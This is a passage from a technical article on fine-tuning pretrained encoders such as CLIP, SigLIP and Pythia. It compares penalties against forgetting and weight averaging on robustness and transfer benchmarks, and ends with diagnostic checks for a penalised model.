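If fine-tuning erases the features that distinguish one make of car from another, a probe for makes of car will get worse, but accuracy on sketches and paintings of ImageNet classes may not change, because ImageNet has no classes for makes of car. If the encoder loses no features, but the new head learns to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, a new probe on any other dataset will work as well as before, but the model will no longer recognise a dog in a line drawing.

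*The Geometry of Robustness* has an example of each kind, and both use CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. FLYP trains both encoders with CLIP's original loss, and GRACE trains on adversarial images. The first column of numbers is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | Three shifted sets | ImageNet-A | Eight unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 55.58 | 32.69 | 59.31 |
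| FLYP | 56.27 | 30.06 | 54.37 |
| GRACE | 54.41 | 20.02 | 59.61 |

FLYP slightly improves average accuracy under distribution shift but loses an average of five points on unrelated datasets, and almost 18 on car models. Part of that loss may come from changes FLYP also makes to the text encoder, which supplies the class vectors for the unrelated datasets. GRACE keeps its accuracy on unrelated datasets but loses 10 points on ImageNet-R and nearly 13 on ImageNet-A.

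CAR-FT matches the pretrained model's judgments of context and leaves the text encoder frozen. Morelli and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under shift from 59.5% to 62.5% but still lowered average accuracy on four unrelated datasets from 86.7% to 85.2%. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues treat lost accuracy under shift as the main measurable symptom of forgetting, but CAR-FT would show no forgetting by that measure.

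### Four encoders under one protocol

Yuan and colleagues compared several penalties on four CLIP encoders, fine-tuning each on ImageNet for ten epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate. L2-SP constrains the weights, LDIFS the features, CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT the image-text scores, and their own FRR-FT the outputs on altered images. The table gives average accuracy on the four standard shifted sets.

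| Method | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 72.02 | 59.44 | 49.79 | 43.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.44 | 54.60 | 45.39 | 41.59 |
| L2-SP | 70.53 | 62.37 | 47.46 | 42.42 |
| LDIFS | 73.05 | 60.43 | 50.09 | 41.69 |
| CAR-FT | 71.92 | 59.26 | 48.31 | 43.42 |
| Lipsum-FT | 72.68 | 54.62 | 45.27 | 41.77 |
| FRR-FT | 74.25 | 63.04 | 52.17 | 46.79 |

Four of these averages differ from those printed in the paper, which do not match its own scores for the individual test sets. The printed averages are 54.10 for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.49 for LDIFS on ViT-B/16, and 43.56 for the pretrained model and 46.29 for FRR-FT on ResNet-50. Yuan and colleagues report that every earlier penalty ends below the pretrained ResNet-50, but CAR-FT ends slightly above it if the pretrained average is 43.06, as given here, rather than the printed 43.56.

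On the three transformers, LDIFS scores slightly higher than the pretrained model, but this is due to ImageNet-V2. Its images resemble the training data so closely that accuracy on them rises with accuracy on ImageNet itself. With LDIFS, ImageNet-V2 accuracy rises by 5 to 9 points on the transformers and by almost 12 on ResNet-50. The next table shows the change from the pretrained model on the other three sets.

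| Method | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −8.4 | −9.4 | −8.7 | −5.8 |
| L2-SP | −4.7 | +1.8 | −6.2 | −1.9 |
| LDIFS | −1.5 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −5.7 |
| CAR-FT | −2.3 | −3.9 | −5.3 | −3.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | −1.7 | −9.5 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| FRR-FT | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

LDIFS is now less accurate than the pretrained model on all four encoders, although on the transformers it still prevents more than 80% of the accuracy loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning. FRR-FT roughly preserves the pretrained model's accuracy but doesn't clearly improve it. On ResNet-50, every earlier penalty, including CAR-FT, is again less accurate than the pretrained model.

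### Possible reasons for the failure on ResNet-50

Yuan and colleagues blame the kinds of distance that the earlier penalties measure. Other explanations are possible, but those below are conjectures because the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

The LDIFS penalty may have been too weak on this encoder, because the fine-tuned model's accuracy is within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and on each of the four shifted sets. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the penalty prevented nearly all the loss of probe accuracy on the same encoder. That was a different test, but it shows that LDIFS can strongly affect a convolutional network.

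Ordinary fine-tuning also improved ResNet-50 the most, raising its ImageNet accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 9.7 for ViT-L/14 and about 13 for the other two transformers. Any penalty on change will interfere more with an encoder that has to change more to fit the task.

A third possibility is batch normalisation, which CLIP's ResNet-50 uses but its transformers do not. Batch normalisation layers rescale features using running averages collected from the training images. During fine-tuning, these averages adapt to ImageNet's photographs, and a penalty on the trained weights does not constrain them. L2-SP's result fits this explanation. Its ImageNet accuracy was 11.8 points lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty was clearly strong, yet accuracy still fell on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. However, a head fitted to photographs could cause the same loss. Repeating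 the run with the running averages frozen would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Two results for the same penalty

Yuan and colleagues report that L2-SP on ViT-B/16 reaches 75.52% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.37% under shift, and in their results it protects the model under shift better than any other earlier penalty. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report 82.87% and 57.34% for the same penalty and model, but in their results L2-SP gives almost no protection under shift.

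The test sets are not the cause, because both papers average over the same four and their scores for the pretrained model agree to within 0.04 points on each. The next table compares the two papers.

| Method | ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues | Shifted, Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | Shifted, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.33 | 59.44 | 68.33 | 59.46 |
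| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.27 | 54.60 | 82.83 | 57.08 |
| L2-SP | 75.52 | 62.37 | 82.87 | 57.34 |
| CAR-FT | 82.66 | 59.26 | 83.27 | 62.98 |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.39 | 54.62 | 83.33 | 62.70 |

The training recipes differ. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 256 images, while Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 512. The first recipe therefore takes twice as many steps at three times the learning rate. This probably explains why ordinary fine-tuning does 2.5 points worse under shift in the first paper, but it can't explain why L2-SP does five points better there.

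Penalty strength explains the two results more easily. A very small λ would give the result of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, where L2-SP differs from ordinary fine-tuning by 0.04 points on ImageNet and 0.26 under shift, about the size of the variation between runs. The result of Yuan and colleagues fits a much larger λ, since L2-SP scores 5.8 points lower on ImageNet and 7.8 higher under shift. The two look like weak and strong settings of the same penalty, though they lie on separate trade-off curves because the recipes differ. Only a sweep over λ with one recipe could confirm this explanation.

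Results on the other encoders give this some support. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, L2-SP lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.8 points on ViT-B/16 and 11.8 on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 it slightly raised ImageNet accuracy and gave only modest protection. The penalty therefore seems to have been strong on the first two encoders and weak on the other two. This could happen with the same λ because the effect of a weight penalty depends on the scale of the inputs and weights, as in the linear model.

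Rankings made at a single λ are therefore unreliable. In one paper, only FRR-FT beats L2-SP on accuracy under shift among the four penalties on ViT-B/16, while in the other, L2-SP is well behind both CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT. Lipsum-FT gains nothing over ordinary fine-tuning in the first paper but gains 5.6 points in the second.

Comparing methods at the same ImageNet accuracy is fairer. LDIFS reached 81.43% on ImageNet and 60.43% under shift. A straight line between the two L2-SP results gives 58.3% under shift at that ImageNet accuracy, about two points below LDIFS. But trade-offs often curve above such a line, so a well-chosen λ might remove the difference. FRR-FT's advantage is somewhat more certain because it beats both L2-SP results on both measures, with 83.28% on ImageNet and 63.04% under shift, although L2-SP remains untested at values of λ between those two.

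Small differences between well-tuned methods have the same problem. When Morelli and colleagues raised the overall penalty strength of SAE-FT from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5% and accuracy under shift rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. At the strength they chose, SAE-FT leads a plain squared penalty on the features by only 0.1 points under shift. That lead is too small to establish which penalty is better, because SAE-FT's own score changes by 0.4 points within that range.

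### Averaging the weights after training

Weight averaging with WiSE-FT is a cheaper way to move along a trade-off curve. After ordinary fine-tuning, the averaged weights are

θ_α = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθ,

where θ⁰ denotes the pretrained weights, θ the fine-tuned ones, and α the share of the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

In the linear model, this is equivalent to a feature penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning reaches W⁰(I − P) + W*, where P projects onto the span of the training images and W* is the best task solution. Averaging this with W⁰ gives

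W = W⁰(I − P) + (1 − α)W⁰P + αW*.

This average is exactly the solution with a feature penalty and a fixed teacher when α = 1/(1 + λ). For example, α = 0.5 gives the same encoder as training with λ = 1. One ordinary fine-tuning run is therefore enough to produce the whole curve, because each new α requires only averaging and evaluating again, while each new λ requires another training run.

That makes a large difference to the compute needed for tuning. Testing ten penalty strengths takes ten training runs, even though the penalty itself can add little time to each step. Morelli and colleagues measured 339 milliseconds per training step without a penalty and 345 with a squared feature penalty, while peak memory rose from 6.4 to 7.0 gigabytes. They note that data loading contributed to variation in their timings, and slow loading can hide some of the time a penalty adds.

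The equivalence is not exact in deep networks, but WiSE-FT performs well in recent comparisons. The table from Morelli and colleagues includes SigLIP2, a later image-text model, and accuracy under shift is again averaged over the four standard sets.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14, shifted | SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 75.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
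| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7 | 65.2 | 82.8 | 60.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.1 | 75.8 | 84.8 | 72.8 |
| SAE-FT | 86.5 | 76.0 | 85.3 | 73.0 |

On SigLIP2, WiSE-FT recovers all the accuracy that fine-tuning lost under distribution shift and also improves accuracy on ImageNet. It comes within 0.2 points of SAE-FT under shift and within half a point on ImageNet. On the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, the gap is the same under shift but wider on ImageNet. The SigLIP2 figures use the best value of α, 0.5, so they show what WiSE-FT can reach with a well-chosen α.

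A poor choice of α gives a much less favourable result. With CLIP ViT-B/32, *The Geometry of Robustness* reports 70.20% on ImageNet for WiSE-FT and 74.86% for ordinary fine-tuning, while average accuracy on three shifted sets is almost the same (56.06% against 55.98%). A small α may explain this. WiSE-FT's weights lie 0.08 from the pretrained ones, as a fraction of the pretrained weights' norm, and the fine-tuned weights lie 0.38 away, so α was only about 0.2 if the average used that same fine-tuned model. With ViT-B/16, the same paper reports that WiSE-FT improved both figures, from 81.30% to 82.50% on ImageNet and from 60.43% to 66.60% on the three shifted sets.

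Model Stock averages the pretrained model with a few separately fine-tuned ones, so it requires more than one training run. In the ViT-B/16 comparison by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, it has the highest ImageNet accuracy, 84.07%, and averages 62.40% across the four shifted test sets. ImageNet-V2 again raises that average. On the other three sets, Model Stock averages 58.3%, slightly below the pretrained model's 58.6%, and it loses six points on ImageNet-R. It suits someone who mainly wants accuracy on the task and on similar photographs.

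A model trained with a penalty can then be averaged with the pretrained model. The linear model predicts no special benefit from this, because training with λ = 1 and then averaging with α = 0.5 keeps 75% of the pretrained map, as does training with λ = 3 alone. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that averaging their FRR-FT model with the pretrained one improved accuracy on ImageNet and under shift for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Mukhoti and colleagues had earlier found that averaging further reduced forgetting in models trained with a penalty.

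A larger penalty would normally lower ImageNet accuracy at some point, so an improvement on both measures suggests that averaging also does something else. It may reduce noise from the end of training, though this is a guess. Trying different values of α needs no further training, so it makes sense to test a few after any penalised run, using images not used in the final evaluation.

### Closeness, flatness and stable features

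*The Geometry of Robustness* argues that, to keep a model robust, fine-tuning has to control the distance from the pretrained weights, the sharpness of the loss and the stability of the features together. Sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Features are stable if ordinary, shifted and adversarial images of the same class have similar features.

The argument starts from an upper bound on "robust risk", the worst of the model's average losses on those three kinds of image. In outline,

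robust risk ≤ training loss + distance term + sharpness term + discrepancy term,

where the last term measures how much the kinds of image differ. A lemma bounds this difference by how far the centre and spread of each class's features move from one kind of image to another.

An upper bound like this can show that controlling all the terms is enough, but not that it is necessary. If one term is large, the guarantee is weak, but the actual risk may still be low. The derivation also drops a square root from the standard inequality it starts from, which makes the stated bound tighter than that inequality supports when the term under the root is small.

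Simple networks show that neither closeness nor flatness is necessary for robustness. A hidden unit that multiplies a positive input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the weights are far apart. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² for an input of 1, both settings fit perfectly. The kind of sharpness in the bound, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to a and b, is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. The second network is about fifty times as sharp but equally robust, because it computes the same function.

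Real fine-tuning may still behave as the account predicts, because gradient descent rarely produces such arrangements. *The Geometry of Robustness* measures the three properties in CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the table, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, in units of 10⁴. Feature alignment is the cosine similarity between the centres of a class's ordinary and shifted images. TeCoA trains the model to classify adversarial images correctly.

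| Method | Distance from pretrained weights | Sharpness | Feature alignment | Three shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 55.98 | 22.47 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.91 | 56.06 | 32.60 |
| TeCoA | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 37.18 | 5.11 |
| GRACE | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 54.41 | 20.02 |

GRACE, the paper's method for meeting all three conditions, does slightly worse on shifted images than ordinary fine-tuning, which meets none of them. The paper's headline out-of-distribution accuracy for GRACE, 57.0%, does not show this because it averages accuracy on shifted sets with accuracy on unrelated datasets. With ViT-B/16, GRACE does better than ordinary fine-tuning on the three shifted sets (63.10% against 60.43%) but worse on ImageNet-A (31.20% against 36.60%).

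Flatness has the weakest support. WiSE-FT is almost as sharp as ordinary fine-tuning but gains ten points on ImageNet-A, while TeCoA is about half as sharp and loses heavily on every shifted set. In the paper's ablation, the out-of-distribution average, which again includes unrelated datasets, was 55.0% without either of GRACE's two extra losses. Adding only the flattening loss lowered it to 53.0% or 54.0%, depending on the version, while adding only the feature-stabilising loss raised it to 56.5%.

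The flattening loss did greatly improve resistance to attack, so flatness may matter for that. But this loss changes both the images and the weights to make the model fail, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of training on adversarial images.

The evidence that staying close to the pretrained weights preserves accuracy on unrelated datasets is mixed. The paper reports a correlation of −0.82 between distance from those weights and this accuracy, and says that methods with a distance above 0.30 lose more than 15% of it. But ordinary fine-tuning has a distance of 0.38 and loses only 2.1 points, from 59.31% to 57.21%. PMG-AFT, another method that trains on adversarial images, stays within 0.13 and loses 14 points. Training on adversarial images probably accounts for much of the correlation, because the three methods that moved furthest all train on them.

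There is better evidence for a link between stable features and robustness. In the table, WiSE-FT has the highest alignment and the best accuracy under shift, and TeCoA has the lowest of both. GRACE and ordinary fine-tuning are an exception, since the one with higher alignment has lower accuracy under shift. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also found that TRACER, which does well under shift, kept its features similar to the pretrained ones, with CKA above 0.97 in every layer of ViT-B/16, while ordinary fine-tuning changed the deeper layers considerably.

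Robustness to distribution shift doesn't always require keeping the features nearly unchanged. In the ViT-B/16 comparison by Morelli and colleagues, WiSE-FT changed the features much more than the squared feature penalty did but was almost as accurate under shift.

High alignment is not enough either, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would have perfect alignment but could not classify anything. The features also have to separate the classes, which only accuracy on labelled images can confirm.

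## Recognising tasks that the pretrained features do not support

A penalty for moving away from a pretrained model preserves the model's gaps and mistakes along with its useful features. If the new task depends on something the encoder does not capture, the encoder has to change, and the penalty makes that change harder.

A model with one feature shows the conflict. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean zero and variance one. The encoder computes ax₁ + bx₂, and pretraining left it with a = 1 and b = 0, so it ignores x₂. A trainable head multiplies the feature by v, and the new task is to output x₂. If the task loss is half the mean squared error, adding a feature penalty of strength λ gives a total loss of

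½[v²a² + (vb − 1)²] + (λ/2)[(a − 1)² + b²].

For a given v, the best encoder has a = λ/(λ + v²) and b = v/(λ + v²), and the total is then

λ(1 + v²)/(2(λ + v²)).

At λ = 2, this total rises from 0.5 towards 1 as v grows. The best model therefore has v = 0, leaves the encoder unchanged and outputs zero for every input. At λ = 0.5, the total falls from 0.5 towards 0.25 as v grows, while the value of a shrinks towards zero. The model learns the task but loses the old feature. The switch between these outcomes happens at λ = 1, and no value of λ gives a model that both learns the task and keeps the old feature.

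The conflict almost disappears if the encoder has a second, unused feature. The encoder can keep x₁ in the first feature and put 0.1x₂ in the second, and the head can multiply the second by ten. The task error is then zero, and even at λ = 2 the penalty is only 0.01. A squared penalty is tiny for a faint new signal, which a trainable head can amplify. Real encoders have hundreds of feature dimensions and may have room for such signals, so a missing feature does not always make a task unlearnable under a penalty.

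### 278 runs of the same pretraining

Whether a model has suitable features can depend on chance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models learned about 5,175 cities from seven kinds of geometric statement, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. The data never include the coordinates of these cities, so each model has to build its own map from the statements.

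In the fine-tuning task, the model receives four cities and must output the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10° counts as correct. During fine-tuning, the four cities in each question are either all in the Americas or all outside them. The generalisation test mixes cities from both groups, so the model needs a single map that places the two groups correctly relative to each other. Random guessing gets 6% of these mixed questions right, and always giving the most common angle gets 10%.

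The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after ordinary fine-tuning their best accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 of the 278 models scored above 20.5%, a threshold just above the best score of any model pretrained without statements linking the two groups. On new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median accuracy was 89%. Many models that failed the mixed questions did as well on these as the models that generalised, so testing only on the fine-tuning task would not have revealed their failure.

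Two interventions support the claim that the map itself causes the difference in accuracy. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates to the network's layers throughout training, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. Supplying coordinates shuffled between cities left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to match the internal features of one of the best models, which raised their accuracy from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training them to match that model's predictions instead had no such effect, even though their predictions became more similar to that model's.

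### What the penalty prevents

Yang and Park then fine-tuned all 278 models again with a feature penalty on the fifth of each model's six layers. The penalty held each model close to its own features as they stood at the start of the current stretch of training, so the target changed as training went on. With the penalty, accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning ranged from 10% to 86% instead of clustering near the top, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

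Their explanation is that gradient descent tends to fit a task by rewriting the representation, even when the task doesn't require it. The angle task doesn't change where the cities are, so a model with a good map can learn the task without changing the map. A model with a poor map can fit the training questions only by distorting the map, which the penalty prevents. Consistent with this, models whose weights changed more during ordinary fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (a correlation of −0.40), and the extra change was in the layers that hold the map.

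The explanation fits the evidence, but the correlations are moderate. Even with the penalty, accuracy on the fine-tuning questions accounts for only about 45% of the variation in accuracy on mixed ones. Low accuracy is also a drawback for someone who needs the model to answer only the fine-tuning kind of question. Without the penalty, the typical model answers 89% of those correctly, including new ones, so the fit that the penalty prevents is useful for this purpose.

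A fixed teacher can hold back good models too. With two good models, ordinary fine-tuning scored 25% to 27% on mixed questions, the moving teacher 31% to 35%, and the fixed teacher 17% to 28%. A poor model stayed between 6% and 9% in every case, so the penalty did not repair it.

The penalty also reduced forgetting less reliably than the CLIP experiments might suggest. Yang and Park measured forgetting in four models trained with a fixed teacher. In the best of them, the error on the original distance task after fine-tuning was 435 map units without the penalty and 183 with it. In the other three, the penalty made no difference. This may be because the penalty compared only fifth-layer features on angle questions, while the error on distances also depends on the last layer and the output weights. A probe on the fifth layer might have shown that more information had survived.

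### The same penalty in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of the study with Pythia, a family of open language models. Each size comes in ten versions that differ only in the pretraining seed. They trained the models on facts about 400 invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then tested the models on which country a person lives in, using 160 people for whom that question had not appeared in training.

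The 160-million-parameter version that did worst after ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 22.2%. A penalty for moving away from its own pretrained features raised this to between 24.4% and 29.1%, depending on the layer. At 410 million parameters, the penalty helped in 12 of 18 settings. One model scored 27.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and improved in all nine of its settings. The other scored 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and improved only when the penalty applied to layer 16. All six of its settings at layers 20 and 22 scored below 37.0%, and the lowest was 30.8%.

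Using a stronger model as the teacher worked better. It raised the smaller model to 40.3% and, with the larger model, beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 36 settings. A penalty can therefore help supply missing features, but only if the teacher has them.

These experiments are small. The main result comes from one artificial world and one new task, and the Pythia runs cover three weak models of modest size. Their scores are also the best from the whole training run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would if the stopping point were chosen in advance. The Pythia runs test whether the penalty improves generalisation, so they leave open whether low accuracy under a penalty identifies unsuitable features in a language model, as it did for the cities.

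### Wildlife photographs

CLIP ViT-B/32's pretrained features seem to be useful for iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs in 182 classes, even though the model scores only 7.46% on it without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues, who developed FRR-FT, report that ordinary fine-tuning raises the score to 64.21%, while fine-tuning with the LDIFS feature penalty raises it to 77.76%. If the pretrained features were useless for this task, preserving them should not help.

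The table shows their results for four CLIP encoders. The last two columns give macro F1 on photographs from cameras not in the training data. A species' F1 score combines the share of its pictures that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it names that species. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with every species weighted equally.

| Encoder | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LDIFS | F1 on new cameras, ordinary | F1 on new cameras, LDIFS |
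|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7.46 | 64.21 | 77.76 | 20.41 | 22.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.55 | 69.59 | 80.69 | 22.30 | 34.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.09 | 63.49 | 78.75 | 15.43 | 27.17 |
| ViT-L/14 | 10.04 | 76.24 | 76.36 | 45.35 | 39.77 |

LDIFS loses its advantage on ViT-L/14, the one encoder for which ordinary fine-tuning worked well. On new cameras, it scores 5.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning with this encoder, and the other five penalised methods also score lower. Oddly, LDIFS is less accurate with the largest encoder than with any of the smaller ones, which suggests that the training settings did not suit all four encoders equally well.

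Yuan and colleagues don't say how they tuned these runs, and it seems that the ordinary runs on the smaller encoders could have done much better. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), who introduced FLYP in *Finetune like you pretrain*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every method on validation images. They report a macro F1 on familiar cameras of 47.5 for a ResNet-50 and 55.8 for an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-L. In the FRR-FT paper, ordinary fine-tuning scores 23.10 and 53.86. The two ResNet-50s may have had different pretraining, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 24 points. LDIFS reached 42.56 and 54.88, so it did not beat the earlier scores either.

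Yuan and colleagues' ablation is another sign that LDIFS may have helped mainly by stabilising a poorly tuned run. FRR-FT's agreement term, which does not use the pretrained model, by itself raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 64.21% to about 71% or 72%. The paper labels its two terms inconsistently, so it is unclear which score belongs to this term. Either way, roughly half of LDIFS's gain was available without preserving anything from pretraining.

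On FMoW, a set of satellite photographs with 62 types of land use, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have worked properly. LDIFS scored within 0.6 points of it on ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, so it neither helped much nor blocked the task, even though pretrained accuracy was only 12% to 26%. L2-SP, the weight penalty, scored 5 to 15 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, and CaRot, which uses a moving teacher, scored 22 to 31 points lower. Scores like CaRot's suggest that the model is not learning the task, but too strong a penalty or too short a run could cause them as easily as missing features could.

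### Why low zero-shot accuracy proves little

Low zero-shot accuracy can come from misaligned text embeddings rather than poor image features. On EuroSAT, for example, CLIP ViT-B/32 scores about 45% zero-shot but more than 95% with a linear probe.

CLIP can represent animals in camera-trap pictures. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), its zero-shot accuracy averaged 72.3% per class over the cameras in another collection, StreamTrap, which would not be possible if it couldn't represent the animals. This score isn't directly comparable with CLIP's score on iWildCam, because a single camera presumably sees far fewer species than iWildCam's 182 classes, which makes the task easier.

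In the city experiment, all 278 models answered the angle questions at chance level before fine-tuning, so zero-shot accuracy could not predict which models would generalise.

### Keeping old classes without learning new features

When a model learns many groups of classes in sequence, protection against forgetting can stop its encoder from improving at all. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, tested this with several methods for adding classes to an image classifier. Each classifier was trained on 500 ImageNet classes, then on 100 more in each of five stages, with 20 stored pictures of every earlier class. After each stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new head on the complete ImageNet training set, so that faults in the original head would not affect their measurement of the encoder.

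With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on all 1,000 classes fell from 60.4% after the first stage to 52.2% after the last. Five methods prevented this loss, including LUCIR, which penalises changes in the direction of the features, and POD, which matches features at several layers. But the accuracy of their encoders changed little, from 62.1–62.9% after the first stage to 62.6–63.5% after the last, although they had trained on twice as many classes by then. An encoder trained on all 1,000 classes at once reached 70.8%.

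Kim and Han then froze the encoder after the first 500 classes and trained only new parts of the head in later stages. This reached a final accuracy of 60.5% without any stored images, higher than any of the five methods reached with their own heads, even though those methods used a great deal of training to protect the encoder. Final accuracy on all classes, the usual measure, does not show whether a method learned new features after the first stage, because good features from that stage can be enough for a high score.

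Adding capacity to the network reduced the conflict. DER, a method that freezes the old encoder and adds a new one at every stage, raised the encoder score from 60.0% to 66.9%. Kim and Han added only a new copy of the last block at each stage and reached 68.4% with about a third of the computation. New features no longer have to replace old ones in these larger networks, as with the unused second feature in the small example.

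It also matters whether the model has a head that can amplify new signals. Image retrieval has none, because the system finds pictures of the same object by comparing features directly. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned SigLIP, an image-text model, to recognise individual products from online shops. They computed a feature penalty on ImageNet pictures and tested retrieval of both products and food. A strong enough penalty kept food retrieval almost exactly at its pretrained level, but every increase in strength made product retrieval worse. With a weight penalty alone, food retrieval fell sharply at every strength that allowed the model to learn products. Retrieval depends on the distances between features, and a faint new signal barely changes them. This may be why the trade-off was steeper than in many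 CLIP classification experiments.

Some methods allow even less change than a penalty does. *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) freezes each weight matrix and learns only one scaling factor for each of its inputs. In the one-feature example, this would multiply the weights 1 and 0 by new factors. The zero would stay zero, so the model could never learn to use x₂. Wang and colleagues report task performance comparable to that of LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices, with less forgetting. They argue that large networks contain enough redundant information for this restriction to do little harm, but that argument holds only for tasks that the pretrained features already support.

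### Faults that the penalty keeps

A pretrained encoder can also contain the wrong information. Suppose its only feature is s + 2g, where s is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and g is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the head has a weight of 1 and a positive score means "cow", a cow on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model classifies it as a camel.

Removing the penalty helps only when the fine-tuning data contain cases that expose the mistake. Suppose the pictures show both animals equally often on both backgrounds. With the head held fixed, the linear model keeps a share λ/(1 + λ) of the pretrained weight on the background. Without a penalty, that weight drops to zero and the cow on sand scores 1. At λ = 3 the weight is still 1.5, so the cow scores −0.5 and is still classified as a camel. But if every cow in the pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, gradient descent leaves the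 cow on sand at −1 for any λ, including zero.

The same mechanism can protect a model from bad cues in the new data. In the coloured-digit experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, the penalty helped because the pretrained model relied on shape instead of colour. If it had relied on colour, the same penalty would have preserved that reliance.

In *FD-Align*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2023) deliberately preserve how a model responds to context. They call information about a picture's setting or style "spurious features", and they want the fine-tuned model to keep recognising it so that the classifier can tell it apart from the object. Their penalty works like CAR-FT's, but they also discard unusual templates and merge similar ones, reducing 80 templates to 20 contexts.

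Song and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on a small subset of ImageNet, then tested how well it learned five new classes at a time from one example of each. On drawings, FD-Align scored 79.27%, far above the pretrained model (67.24%) but almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning (79.01%). On traffic signs, it scored 57.32%, below both the pretrained model (58.51%) and ordinary fine-tuning (62.92%). On satellite images, it scored 60.39%, below ordinary fine-tuning (64.49%).

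Song and colleagues suggest that traffic-sign pictures contain little except the sign, so preserving the response to context only hinders fine-tuning. For satellite images, they suspect that the templates describe the wrong contexts. The choice of templates does affect accuracy. When they used seven hand-picked templates without filtering, average accuracy over 11 datasets with 16 examples per class was 66.30%, against 73.43% for ordinary fine-tuning and 74.38% for the full method. One of the seven, "itap of a" ("itap" is an internet abbreviation for "I took a picture"), was the kind of outlier their filter removes.

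FD-Align's penalty does not distinguish between recognising a context and relying on it. It keeps information about grass in the features, which is harmless if the head ignores grass. Similarly, in SAE-FT, the method based on sparse components, the addition penalty that Morelli and colleagues use can block new misleading cues, but a background component that was already active can grow stronger without being penalised. Neither experiment measures how much of an existing bias survives fine-tuning. Measuring this would require pictures that reverse the usual pairing of object and background, such as cows on sand, and a comparison of the errors with and without the penalty.

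### Finding out whether the penalty is the problem

When a penalised model learns a task poorly, the cause may be missing features, a badly chosen λ or an ordinary training fault. The following checks help tell them apart.

1. Before fine-tuning, train a linear probe on the pretrained features. High accuracy means that the features already support the task. Low accuracy is only a warning, since CLIP went from 65% with a probe to 97% after fine-tuning with LDIFS on house numbers. Probing earlier layers, or using a probe with one hidden layer, may find information that a linear probe on the final features misses.
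2. Fine-tune without a penalty, and tune the learning rate, weight decay and length of training for this run separately. If the result is well below what others report for the same encoder and data, fix that before judging any penalty.
3. When sweeping λ, record accuracy on the training images as well as on validation images. Missing features show up as a failure to fit the training images. High training accuracy with low validation accuracy indicates overfitting instead.
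4. Compare the penalised and unpenalised models on inputs that combine familiar elements in new ways, such as mixed questions about cities or animals from new cameras. For a rare-class problem, use a measure like macro F1, because overall accuracy can rise while the model ignores most species.

The first three checks give the patterns below. "Penalised" refers to the values of λ that are strong enough to prevent forgetting.

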